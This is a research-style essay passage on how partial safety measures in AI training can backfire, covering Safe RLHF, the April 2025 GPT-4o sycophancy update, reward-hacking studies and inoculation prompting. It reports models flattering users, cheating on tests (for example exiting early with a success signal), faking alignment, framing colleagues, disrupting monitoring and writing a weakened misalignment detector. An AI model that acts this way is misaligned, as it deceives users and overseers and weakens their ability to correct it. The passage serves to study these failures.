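The researchers also compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 5 or more favoured harmlessness too much, and weights of 0.5 or less favoured helpfulness too much. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. At each point in training, Safe RLHF also maximises a weighted sum, with λ as the weight, so its advantage must come from finding a better weight or from changing the weight during training. The researchers tested no weights between 2 and 5, so the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

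These results don't support the claim that partial safety does harm. The fixed weights show an ordinary trade-off between two objectives that are both scored in training, and no condition had to go unmet. The final model was also safer and more helpful than the starting model. But the results date from 2023 and come from a model that was small even then, so later comparisons are more informative.

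### Later versions, and one that did harm

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) tested four methods against the same starting model. The table shows how often each method's answers won and their average cost, where lower is safer.

| Method | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 72.5% | 60.7% | −0.57 |
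| RLSF | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.10 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | −3.03 |

The first row is a baseline trained on helpfulness with no safety term. Safe RLHF beats it on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Training on helpfulness alone still made answers more harmless than the starting model's, because helpful answers in this setting also tend to be harmless. When objectives agree this much, adding a safety limit need not make answers less helpful.

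RLSF, however, did worse than training on helpfulness alone, even on harmlessness. It also uses feedback to keep a system safe, but it was designed for continuous control, such as moving a robot. It infers a yes-or-no cost for each small step from feedback on longer stretches of behaviour, and the paper attributes the poor results to this approach being a bad fit for whole written answers. The result supports the worse-than-none claim if "none" means the same training without the safety term. It doesn't if "none" means no further training, because RLSF's answers still beat the starting model's slightly more than half the time. As with the agent that knocked the sushi off the belt, using a better version of the condition removed the problem.

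PbCRL, the paper's own method, is designed to represent rare high costs more accurately. Its average cost is almost the same as Safe RLHF's, but it wins noticeably more often on harmlessness, so average cost doesn't fully measure how harmless the answers are.

### What a limit on the average allows

In the three-answer example, the limit led to the partial answer because every answer had to meet it. A limit on average safety does not have this effect. If the average must be at least 4, the model can give full instructions 60 percent of the time and refuse the other 40 percent. This meets the limit and has an average helpfulness of 6, compared with 4 for always giving the partial answer.

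Using the multiplier gives the same result. The model maximises helpfulness plus λ times safety, so full instructions score highest when λ is below 1, and a refusal scores highest when λ is above 1. At exactly 1, the two tie at 10 and the partial answer scores 8. Adjusting λ can change how often the model gives each extreme answer but can never make the partial answer the best one. In practice, a KL penalty would leave the model giving the partial answer some of the time. Even so, a developer who wants every answer to be a moderate compromise can't get that by limiting the average. The limit would still improve on training without one, which would lead the model to always give full instructions.

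A limit on average cost can also miss rare, severe harms. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 90, the average is −0.09, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a comparison of the whole distribution of costs. Its condition, first-order stochastic dominance, requires that the share of answers above any given cost be no larger than in a reference set. If no answer in the reference set has a cost above 50, the model with one answer at 90 fails, whatever its average. Developers can also give more weight to the worst cases.

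Other successors change different parts of the method. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of the moving multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several more, including HC-RLHF, which requires high confidence that the model is safe, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes an answer.

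These methods still depend on learned scores. In Dai and colleagues' tests, a cost model fitted to data from all three rounds correctly classified answers as safe or harmful 85.83 percent of the time, so it misjudged about one in seven. It correctly identified the more harmful of two answers 70.44 percent of the time. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still takes its cost scores from this model. The crowdworkers' judgements are better evidence that Safe RLHF reduced harm, since they did not depend on the cost model's scores.

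A cost model also gives little information about kinds of harm that annotators did not consider. Because it gives one score for all 14 categories, a language model could become worse in one category and improve in another without breaking the limit. If the cost model recognised only the crude shortcut in the earlier example, a strict enough limit would act like a ban on that shortcut alone, and the system would switch to the subtle shortcut, which was worse. This is an inference from the structure of the method, and nobody appears to have demonstrated it with Safe RLHF. To find out how much it matters in practice, researchers have to measure harms that the training did not score.

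### Measuring harms that training did not target

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Llama-7B. The training data were about 100,000 pairs of answers from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness released by Anthropic. They first fine-tuned each model to imitate the preferred answers. They then trained one copy of the resulting model with PPO and a reward model, and another with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the comparisons without a separate reward model. They tested the models before fine-tuning, after imitation and at the end.

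| Measure | What the test counts | Change by the end | When it mostly happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Wrong actions the model fails to call wrong | 31% better | Imitation, then PPO or DPO |
| Bias | Stereotypes the model agrees with | 150% worse | Imitation |
| Truthfulness | Correct answers to 817 multiple-choice questions | 25% worse | Imitation |
| Privacy | Personal details the model reveals after the user asks it to keep them private | 12% worse | PPO or DPO |
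| Toxicity | The most toxic of five continuations | Little change | Slight rise, then fall |

The percentages are relative changes averaged over the models and both algorithms. On ethics, for example, the models missed 56.8 percent of wrong actions at first, 38.3 percent after training with PPO, and 40.3 percent after training with DPO.

The training data explains the toxicity result. The preferred answers were less toxic than the rejected ones, but 5.7 percent of them were still highly toxic. The models learned some toxicity by imitating the preferred answers, then learned from the comparisons to avoid the worse answer in each pair. Li and colleagues suggest that bias rose because training on helpfulness made the models more inclined to agree with whatever the user had said. This would also fit the privacy result, where the models gave in to the user's most recent request.

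A habit of agreeing could also account for the improvement in ethics, which is the one clear success in the table. In the bias test, the model says whether it agrees with a stereotype, so every "yes" makes its score worse. In the ethics test, it says whether an action is against human morality, and every "yes" improves its score because all 983 actions are wrong. A model that said "yes" more often would therefore look both more biased and more ethical. Li and colleagues do not raise this possibility, and their ethics test can't rule it out because it includes no innocent actions.

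These models were worse on bias, truthfulness and privacy than they were before any preference training. On those measures, this supports the claim that meeting some conditions is worse than meeting none, if "none" means no optimisation. It does not show that adding safety data did the damage, because the study has no version trained on helpfulness alone, and the researchers suspect that the helpfulness data caused much of it. The table also does not show whether the models were worse overall, because that depends on how much each measure matters. The researchers expect similar trends in larger models but tested none above 7 billion parameters.

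*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) makes the comparison that Li and colleagues lacked. The researchers trained models with and without safety data, kept everything else the same, and tested whether the models stuck to a document they were given or overrode it without saying so. On documents about safety topics, leaving out the safety data made the models more faithful, by 2.2 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 7.5 points after DPO. But it also cut their alignment scores from 88.2 to 49.6 and from 80.1 to 48.4, lowered their capability scores, and made them slightly less faithful on other documents. The safety data therefore did unintended harm on one measure, which fits the more-is-worse pattern, but the models are better overall with it unless faithfulness on safety topics matters many times more than the other measures.

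Comparisons across existing models are weaker evidence, because the models differ in many ways besides their safety training. *aiXamine* (2026) ran 46 tests on over 120 models and found that how well a model protected privacy was almost unrelated to its other safety and security scores. General safety training therefore may not protect privacy, but this result doesn't show that it harms privacy.

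*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026), a position paper, makes the stronger claim that safety training can leave an agent less safe than the model it started from. The paper considers an action safe only if it does what the user intended, stays within the authority the user granted, and does not serve an attacker. A score that records only whether the agent refused or complied ignores authority and cannot separate the other two conditions. The paper cites an earlier experiment involving account deletion, in which a model trained against attacks was less safe than its base model. If this result holds up, meeting only some of the conditions left the model less safe than it was before the training, which is the right baseline for this comparison. But a single cited result is weak support for a general claim.

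A similar effect may also appear without any training. In *Alignment Backfire* (2026), researchers added a safety instruction to the prompts of groups of interacting models. An overall safety indicator improved in English, but an index of what the study calls internal fragmentation worsened in 15 of the 16 languages tested. Whether this counts as harm depends on whether that index measures something people should care about.

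### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The best-known case of several reward signals going wrong together is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of people's approval, often through flattery and agreement. The updated model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

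In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed itself for focusing too much on short-term feedback. According to its more detailed second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI usually tests such changes separately before combining them, and each of these "had looked beneficial individually".

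The change OpenAI describes most fully was an extra reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This looked useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. ChatGPT's memory sometimes made the effects worse too, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* reproduces comments by Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who said this was the first time the company had added a reward from thumbs data. He thought using such data at all was risky, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

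Each new signal that developers add to a weighted sum of rewards reduces the influence of the existing signals, even if those are unchanged. Two additions that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one. Developers then add two signals, each of which improves the model in some other way, worth 1 point of true value, but scores the flattering answer 2 points above the honest one. If all the signals have equal weight, the honest answer still scores 1 point higher after either addition alone, but the flattering answer scores 1 point higher after both.

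| Signals added | Honest answer's lead | Answer the model gives | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | Honest | 0 |
| First only | 1 | Honest | 1 |
| Second only | 1 | Honest | 1 |
| Both | −1 | Flattering | −5 |

Each signal reduces the honest answer's lead, but this has no visible effect until the lead is gone. Tests of either signal alone would show only the improvement.

This reverses the second-best pattern. In the earlier example of the two shortcuts, banning the crude one was bad alone but good when combined with the other ban. Here, each change is good alone but bad when combined with the other. We can measure this interaction by taking the value with both changes, subtracting the value with each one alone, and adding back the value with neither. The shortcuts give 5 + 10 + 2 − 2 = 15, so the bans are worth more together than separately. The reward signals give −5 − 1 −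 1 + 0 = −7, so they are worth less together. A developer should therefore be slow to reject a safeguard because it fails on its own in the first case, and slow to accept a change because it succeeds on its own in the second.

The episode supports the more-is-worse claim if we count pleasing users as one of the conditions OpenAI wanted to meet. It doesn't support the worse-than-none claim, because the update was worse than the previous version of GPT-4o, which already had extensive safety training, including the signal that kept sycophancy down. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said only that each change "may have played a part", and did not publish results for versions with some of the changes removed.

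By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Testing the combined model did not catch the problem. OpenAI had evaluated the model before release, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried it and seemed to like it, but their approval was poor evidence that the model wasn't sycophantic, since a sycophantic model seeks approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model because of the users' response. It has since called that decision wrong and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's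 behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

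## Forbidding cheating in training that still rewards it

Developers can reward bad behavior by accident, as OpenAI did with flattery in GPT-4o. If they suspect that their training rewards cheating, they can easily tell the model not to cheat. But if cheating still earns the most reward, the model may learn to cheat anyway, and learn to disobey instructions in the process. In an experiment at Anthropic, models that learned to cheat despite a strict warning later misbehaved far more in other ways than models that had permission to cheat. This may be the closest experimental match to the second-best pattern, but it is less clear whether the warning was worse than no instruction.

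### How cheating can spread

The harm from reward hacking can extend beyond cheating on programming tests. Wang and colleagues describe how a trick that exploits one weak test can turn into a general habit of exploiting evaluators. In a stranger effect, called emergent misalignment, a model that learns to behave badly in one narrow area also misbehaves in unrelated ones, in ways that earned no reward in training.

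*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and others discovered the effect. They fine-tuned a model to answer coding requests with code containing security flaws that the users had not asked for and were not told about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

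Models trained on secure code did not do this. In the standard tests, models trained on the same insecure code did not either if the users in the training data had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Both insecure datasets contained the same answers, so the spread must depend partly on what the answers imply about the model that gives them. Hiding a flaw in someone's code suggests malice in a way that supplying one on request does not.

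Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions. The training data need not be harmful to cause it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced some misalignment by training a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

### Anthropic's experiment

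In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether cheating learned through reinforcement learning would spread in the same way. They gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its reward, then trained it in real programming environments, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

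Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute and described its design in more detail. The researchers can give the model the hints by explaining the hacks in the prompt, or by first training it on invented articles and blog posts about the hacks, so that the prompt doesn't have to mention them. One hack is to end the program with a success signal before the tests can fail.

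After training, six evaluations measure misalignment other than cheating. Some consist of general questions, while others test whether the model will disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague. The malign generalisation score is the average of the six. The evaluations do not use the training prompt, so they measure only changes in behaviour that carry over to a new context.

After Anthropic's model learned to cheat, it also considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined bad actors and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

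The researchers then changed what the prompt said about cheating. The Decoder reports that strict warnings against cheating led to far more misalignment than prompts that encouraged it. According to Dubiński and colleagues, permissive prompts reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 percent.

The explanation may be the same as for the insecure code. When a model cheats after being warned not to, training rewards it for breaking a rule. If the prompt allows cheating, the same action is consistent with following instructions, so rewarding it is less likely to make the model generally disobedient or malicious.

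The comparison supports the optimality claim, because the strictest instruction is not the best one when the environment rewards cheating, just as full clarity was not the best choice for inaccurate explanations. Supporting the worse-than-none claim would require comparing forbidding cheating with saying nothing about it. The Decoder's account compares warnings only with permission, and even a large benefit from permission would not show that a warning is worse than saying nothing.

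### Forbidding cheating or saying nothing

Golechha and colleagues tested six versions of the prompt on Olmo 7B, a small open model. One had no added instruction, one was neutral, two discouraged hacking and two permitted or requested it. The model learned to hack in all six runs, soonest with a request to hack and latest with an instruction not to.

Permissive prompts led to the highest misalignment on the two most informative tests, the opposite of Anthropic's result. But there was only one run per prompt, and on the discussion page for Golechha and colleagues' study, one of the researchers agreed that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much.

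A somewhat better comparison comes from another part of the study, in which the researchers trained several models on the invented documents. In some runs, the prompt used in later training did not mention the hacks. In others, because of a configuration mistake, it described the hacks and told the model not to use them. The table gives the malign generalisation score for each run with reported results.

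| Model | Prompt says nothing about hacks | Prompt describes and forbids hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 12.8%, 10.0% | 10.1%, 14.8% |
| Olmo 32B | 6.3%, 5.7% | 5.6% |

For Olmo 7B, the average is 11.4 percent without the ban and about 12.5 percent with it. That gap is smaller than the difference between two runs of the same kind. For Olmo 32B, the scores are slightly lower with the ban. These results are therefore not good evidence that a ban is worse than saying nothing, though the researchers found several extremely bad responses in the runs that combined the documents with the ban.

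These scores also depend heavily on one test. In the run that scored 12.8 percent, the model framed a colleague 65 percent of the time, but its misalignment rate was no higher than 5.5 percent on any other test. Training on the documents had already raised misalignment in Olmo 32B before any reinforcement learning, so rewarded cheating may not explain the whole score.

The ban had a different drawback for two other open models, GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, which did not learn to hack from the documents alone but did when the prompt described the hacks and forbade them. A detailed prohibition may therefore teach a model how to cheat. Because the description causes this effect, a developer could avoid it by forbidding cheating in general terms.

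### The two conditions together

The designers want environments that don't reward cheating and a model that is told not to cheat. The table combines results from Anthropic's model and the open models because no single experiment covers all four cells with the same model and prompts.

| | Prompt forbids cheating | Prompt does not forbid cheating |
|---|---|---|
| **Environment rewards cheating** | High misalignment at Anthropic (measured); lower and inconsistent in open models (measured) | With permission, much lower at Anthropic (measured). With silence, about the same as with a ban in open models (measured) |
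| **Cheating is impossible** | Lower than with rewarded cheating in most open models (measured) | With silence, lower in Olmo 32B but less clearly so in Olmo 7B (measured). With permission, probably low (inferred) |

The measurements in the bottom row come from runs in which Golechha and colleagues disabled the hacks and otherwise kept the training the same. Anthropic's model would probably also do well with a ban in environments it could not cheat, but that is an inference.

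If this holds, the ban can do damage only when the environment is unsound. That would fit the second-best pattern, but it would fit the worse-than-none claim only if, in the top row, the ban also did worse than saying nothing.

A ban on cheating may prevent some of it, but each act of cheating that training still rewards may then do more to make the model generally disobedient. Whether the ban helps overall depends on which effect is larger. Suppose that without a ban, training rewards 900 acts of cheating, each of which adds one unit of misalignment. If a ban triples the damage from each act, it helps only if fewer than 300 rewarded acts remain. Although a ban that stops all cheating is clearly good, one that only delays it may do net harm in a long training run.

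The figures are invented, but the experiments show both ends of this range. The strictest prompt in the *Countdown-Code* experiment stopped the cheating, although true performance fell to zero. The ban on Olmo 7B only delayed cheating. A developer considering a ban should therefore check whether the model still obeys it late in training.

### What ordinary safety training left behind

Anthropic also tried to repair the model with RLHF on ordinary conversations. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like evaluations, but up to 70 percent of the original misalignment remained on some agentic evaluations, where the model carries out a task, often with tools, instead of just answering a question. Anthropic's researchers called this context-dependent misalignment.

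All else equal, the repaired model is better than the unrepaired one, but it could still lead to a worse outcome if the repair changes what the developers do. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of chats and 10 percent of agentic tasks, and the developers test only chats. They would notice the problem and hold the model back. If a repair reduced the rates to 0 percent in chats and 7 percent in agentic tasks, they might release it. More generally, penalising visible signs of misbehaviour can leave the behaviour in place but make it harder to see.

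Dubiński and colleagues reproduced the pattern under simpler conditions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After all 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the prompt asked it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was about ten times higher but still only 0.41 percent, so the misalignment that remains after chat training is not always large.

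Mixing the good and bad data together left much more misalignment. When a fifth of the training examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of standard questions but to 22.3 percent with the coding format. In another experiment, a fifth of the examples were recipes for fish dishes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well unless the conversation involved the sea. None of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent were when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

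In each case, the model's behaviour depended on whether the prompt resembled the bad examples. Developers can write tests that resemble those examples if they know about them, but a developer who doesn't know that the data contain poisoned fish recipes, for example, is unlikely to ask the model about fishing.

### Inoculation prompting

Anthropic's permissive prompts are an example of inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training and leave the request out afterwards. Two papers with the same main title introduced the method in October 2025.

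In a harmless first test, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples carried no special instruction, the model learned both habits. When every example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often kept the capitals. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to use Spanish in general.

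The same approach reduced emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that normally cause it, including insecure code and reward hacking. When tested without the prompt, the trained models rarely gave misaligned answers, although they still showed the narrow behaviour in the data. A control prompt about writing code, with no mention of flaws, did not prevent misalignment, so the effect seems to depend partly on the prompt's meaning.

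Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method directly to cheating. They trained a small model on programming solutions written to pass only the visible test, and told it in each example to write code that would fail on other inputs. The model later wrote correct solutions more often and cheated less than one trained on the same data without the instruction. With two of the four prompts they tried, it did better than before training, although every example was a cheat. It had probably learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the bad solutions.

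Prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally worked better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. In the fifth, none of the prompts made the original model cheat, so this rule gave no way to choose among them. Small changes in wording could also matter a lot. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the prompt much less effective. According to the summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, longer training sometimes weakened the benefit.

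There are at least two explanations for why permission to cheat helps. The original explanation was that permission makes cheating consistent with the instructions, so the model doesn't learn to disobey. But in a comment on the *Inoculation prompting* announcement, a member of the project argued that the prompt works by making the model behave worse than the training data, which removes the pressure to strengthen the part of the model that cheats.

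The evil-assistant prompt fits the second explanation better. An instruction to be malicious does not imply a liking for bad recorder music, yet it reduced the misalignment that this liking caused. If this explanation is right, the change from a ban to permission may matter less than how strongly the prompt brings out bad behaviour. Both explanations could also be partly right, since Anthropic's prompts and Tan's differed greatly in tone.

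### When the behaviour comes back

After inoculation, prompts that resemble the one used in training can still trigger the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that caused it to adopt a Hitler persona when users asked for a particular answer format. Without inoculation, it gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of answers in that format. They then trained ten models with the added prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, this largely suppressed the persona when there was no system prompt. But when they used the training prompt again, the models identified as Hitler almost every time.

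In that context, inoculation was worse than no inoculation. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. But rates varied widely between models, and with a different inoculation prompt, only very similar prompts brought it back. The effect on general misalignment was also smaller. Without a system prompt, inoculation reduced misalignment from 11 to 6 percent, and repeating the training prompt raised it to 13 percent.

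Anthropic's result may be more reliable because its model learned from its own answers, written under the permissive prompt. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by training GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. With the original prompt restored, 11.6 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when it had trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6 percent when it had trained on another model's. In a separate test with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data lowered the rate from 18.4 percent, in an earlier version without reasoning, to 3.1 percent.

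The source of the answers may also explain why Anthropic could use general permission. Mallen points out that Wichers and colleagues needed specific prompts for the best results, and writing those prompts requires knowing how the model will cheat. When a model writes its answers under a permissive prompt, the permission can cover cheats that the developers never thought of. Anthropic also tried adding permission to existing answers and then fine-tuning on them, but this did not prevent misalignment, especially on agentic tasks.

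Permission may not account for all of the apparent benefit. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* tested irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. With some of these, the model also learned to associate the behaviour with the prompt, and so showed less of it when the prompt was removed. Rewording the inoculation prompt in thousands of ways weakened this association, but usually brought back some of the unwanted behaviour along with the wanted behaviour. The tests used weaker models and one run per result, so they do not show how much this affects Anthropic's 75 to 90 percent figure.

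### Better versions and remaining failures

Several 2026 studies tried to keep the benefit while making the behaviour harder to bring back. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the inoculation prompt to only part of the training data. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) uses an invented word and compares this approach with other versions. The table shows some of its results for two models on one task. "Leakage" measures the unwanted trait when the prompt is absent, "trigger rate" measures how often other prompts bring it back, and "retention" measures how much of the wanted trait remains.

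| Method | Qwen: leakage | Qwen: trigger rate | Qwen: retention | OLMo: leakage | OLMo: trigger rate | OLMo: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 0.887 | 54.2% | 89.7% | 0.425 | 1.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard prompt | 0.285 | 43.9% | 19.3% | 0.424 | 13.9% | 25.8% |
| Part of the data | 0.137 | 32.1% | 96.2% | 0.244 | 12.2% | 48.5% |
| Invented word | 0.119 | 0.1% | 98.5% | 0.216 | 1.0% | 48.8% |

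Standard inoculation greatly reduces leakage in Qwen but also removes most of the wanted trait. In OLMo, it leaves leakage unchanged, makes the trait easier to trigger and halves retention, so it is worse than no inoculation. Both newer versions reduce leakage in OLMo, and the one using the invented word does so with almost no loss of the wanted trait.

An invented word does not always solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used one at an earlier stage of training, and a prompt that mentioned quarantine, an idea related to the invented word, raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on familiar kinds of question. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to look for such prompts. The prompts that bring the behaviour back most strongly tend to produce internal activity similar to the training prompt's,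 and this similarity predicts their strength better than similarity in wording does.

Earlier safety training may also make inoculation prompts less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that these prompts often failed to bring out the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the models had already learned to reject harmful requests. It proposes using a removable addition to the model instead of a prompt. If the paper's explanation is right, this is another interaction between safeguards that testing either one alone would miss.

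Sometimes inoculation removes a bad behaviour without producing the good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested whether models would correct a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. The most effective placement of the prompt reduced agreement with the user by 20.9 percentage points on average, but the models gave a genuine correction in fewer than 0.6 percent of responses under every condition. Instead, they refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's mistake, so measuring only agreement would have made the prompt look successful.

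*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports more encouraging results. Strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent in three 6.9-billion-parameter models. It worked about as well in the two models that had received alignment training earlier as in the one that had not, so the two safeguards did not interfere with each other.

### Permission as a stopgap

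The best option would be to stop rewarding cheating rather than permit it, because the model would then learn to do the task and a ban would be harmless. Permitting cheating does not correct the reward, and in the open-model experiment it made the model learn to cheat sooner.

But developers can't always fix the environments. Wichers and colleagues developed their method because better checks can be expensive or infeasible, especially as models approach superhuman ability. Anthropic treats permission as a backstop for cheating it fails to detect, and says it already uses the method when training Claude. Anthropic can therefore use permissive prompts while it keeps improving the environments.

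A stopgap can become harmful once someone fixes the original fault, as low clarity did after the explanations became accurate. There is some evidence that permitting cheating carries less of this risk. When Wichers and colleagues used inoculation prompts on clean data, the models did not become significantly worse at their tasks, though one became worse at following instructions. These were supervised experiments, so developers would still need to check the effect in reinforcement learning.

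When developers inoculate selectively and are unsure whether an example contains cheating, it is safer to inoculate it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, leaving bad examples uninoculated increased leakage at every error rate tested, while inoculating good examples made comparatively little difference.

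## Cases where coming closer to success makes failure worse

Anthropic's ban on cheating could do harm only because the training reward was faulty. A cruder fault occurred at OpenAI in 2019, when a coding error reversed the sign of a reward. Because some safeguards still worked, the result was probably worse than if all of them had failed.

### The reversed reward

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. Labellers picked the best of four continuations to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning then maximised

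R = r − β × log(π/ρ)

where r is the reward model's score for a continuation, π is the probability that the model in training gives it, and ρ is the probability that the starting model gave it. On average, the second term is the KL penalty. The researchers asked labellers to judge tone and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they left the penalty out of a similar run, the model wrote things like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

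The bug flipped the sign of the reward and, according to the paper, the sign of the KL penalty as well. If both terms had ended up reversed, training would have rewarded the model for moving away from natural language, and the text would have fallen apart. But it stayed fluent. The paper doesn't write out the algebra, but one reading of the formula fits. Flipping R as a whole reverses both terms, and flipping the penalty again restores it. The model was then maximising

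−r − β × log(π/ρ)

A popular retelling by Writer blames a single minus sign, but one minus sign in front of R would have reversed the penalty too.

Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative and never choose it, even if it was cheerful. Explicit text therefore got very low scores, and because the training was reversed, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent.

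An example with invented figures shows why the penalty mattered. Suppose the starting model writes explicit text once in 1,000 attempts, gibberish once in 10³⁰, and ordinary text otherwise. Explicit text scores −4, the other two score 0, and β is 0.4. With the penalty working, the best policy multiplies each text's original probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results. Reversing the scores multiplies the probability of explicit text by about 22,000 before rescaling, so it makes up 96 percent of the output. Gibberish still scores 0 and remains practically impossible. If the penalty is reversed as well, always writing explicit text gives a total reward of 6.8, while always writing gibberish gives 27.6, because the reversed penalty adds more reward for text that was originally less likely.

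| Sign of the reward | KL term | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Penalises departures | Fluent, cheerful text (measured) |
| Correct | Rewards departures | Gibberish (inferred) |
| Reversed | Penalises departures | Fluent, explicit text (measured) |
| Reversed | Rewards departures | Gibberish (inferred) |

If gibberish is useless but harmless, the bottom two rows support the worse-than-none claim, because the model with one working safeguard did worse than a model with neither would have. It also did worse than the untrained model, which rarely wrote such things. Nobody trained a model with neither safeguard, but the formula leaves little doubt about the result.

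The rule about explicit text was another safeguard that backfired. Without it, labellers would have marked explicit text down less, and the reversed training would probably have produced mostly gloomy stories. Labellers could not correct the problem through their ratings, because the reversed sign rewarded the text they rated low. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when it had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line.

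### Losing a single value

The accident is a small example of what some writers on AI call a near miss, in which a system gets human values almost right and the result is worse than if it had ignored them. People often cite *Value is Fragile*, an essay by the early AI alignment writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, to support this idea, but its thesis is different. Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. Losing even one value could remove almost all of that worth. For example, a powerful AI that kept every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

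The complexity of value thesis implies that partial success may gain us nothing, but not that it is worse than no success. If an AI with all human values but one produces a future worth about 0, and an AI with none of them does too, then the near miss is no worse than the complete miss. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* describes the expected result as possibly just a dull loss, without any attempt to be evil. The theorems on incomplete rewards don't show that partial success is worse than none either, since they mainly compare optimising an incomplete reward with not optimising at all.

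We also can't infer how likely a miss is from fragility alone. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) accepts that only a narrow range of futures may be very good, but rejects the inference that such futures are very unlikely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed for those shapes.

### Keeping away from the worst designs

*Separation from hyperexistential risk* (Yudkowsky, 2017) gives a reason why a system with nearly correct values would produce something terrible rather than just worthless. A hyperexistential risk is the risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. Making paperclips is the standard example of a goal unrelated to anything people value.

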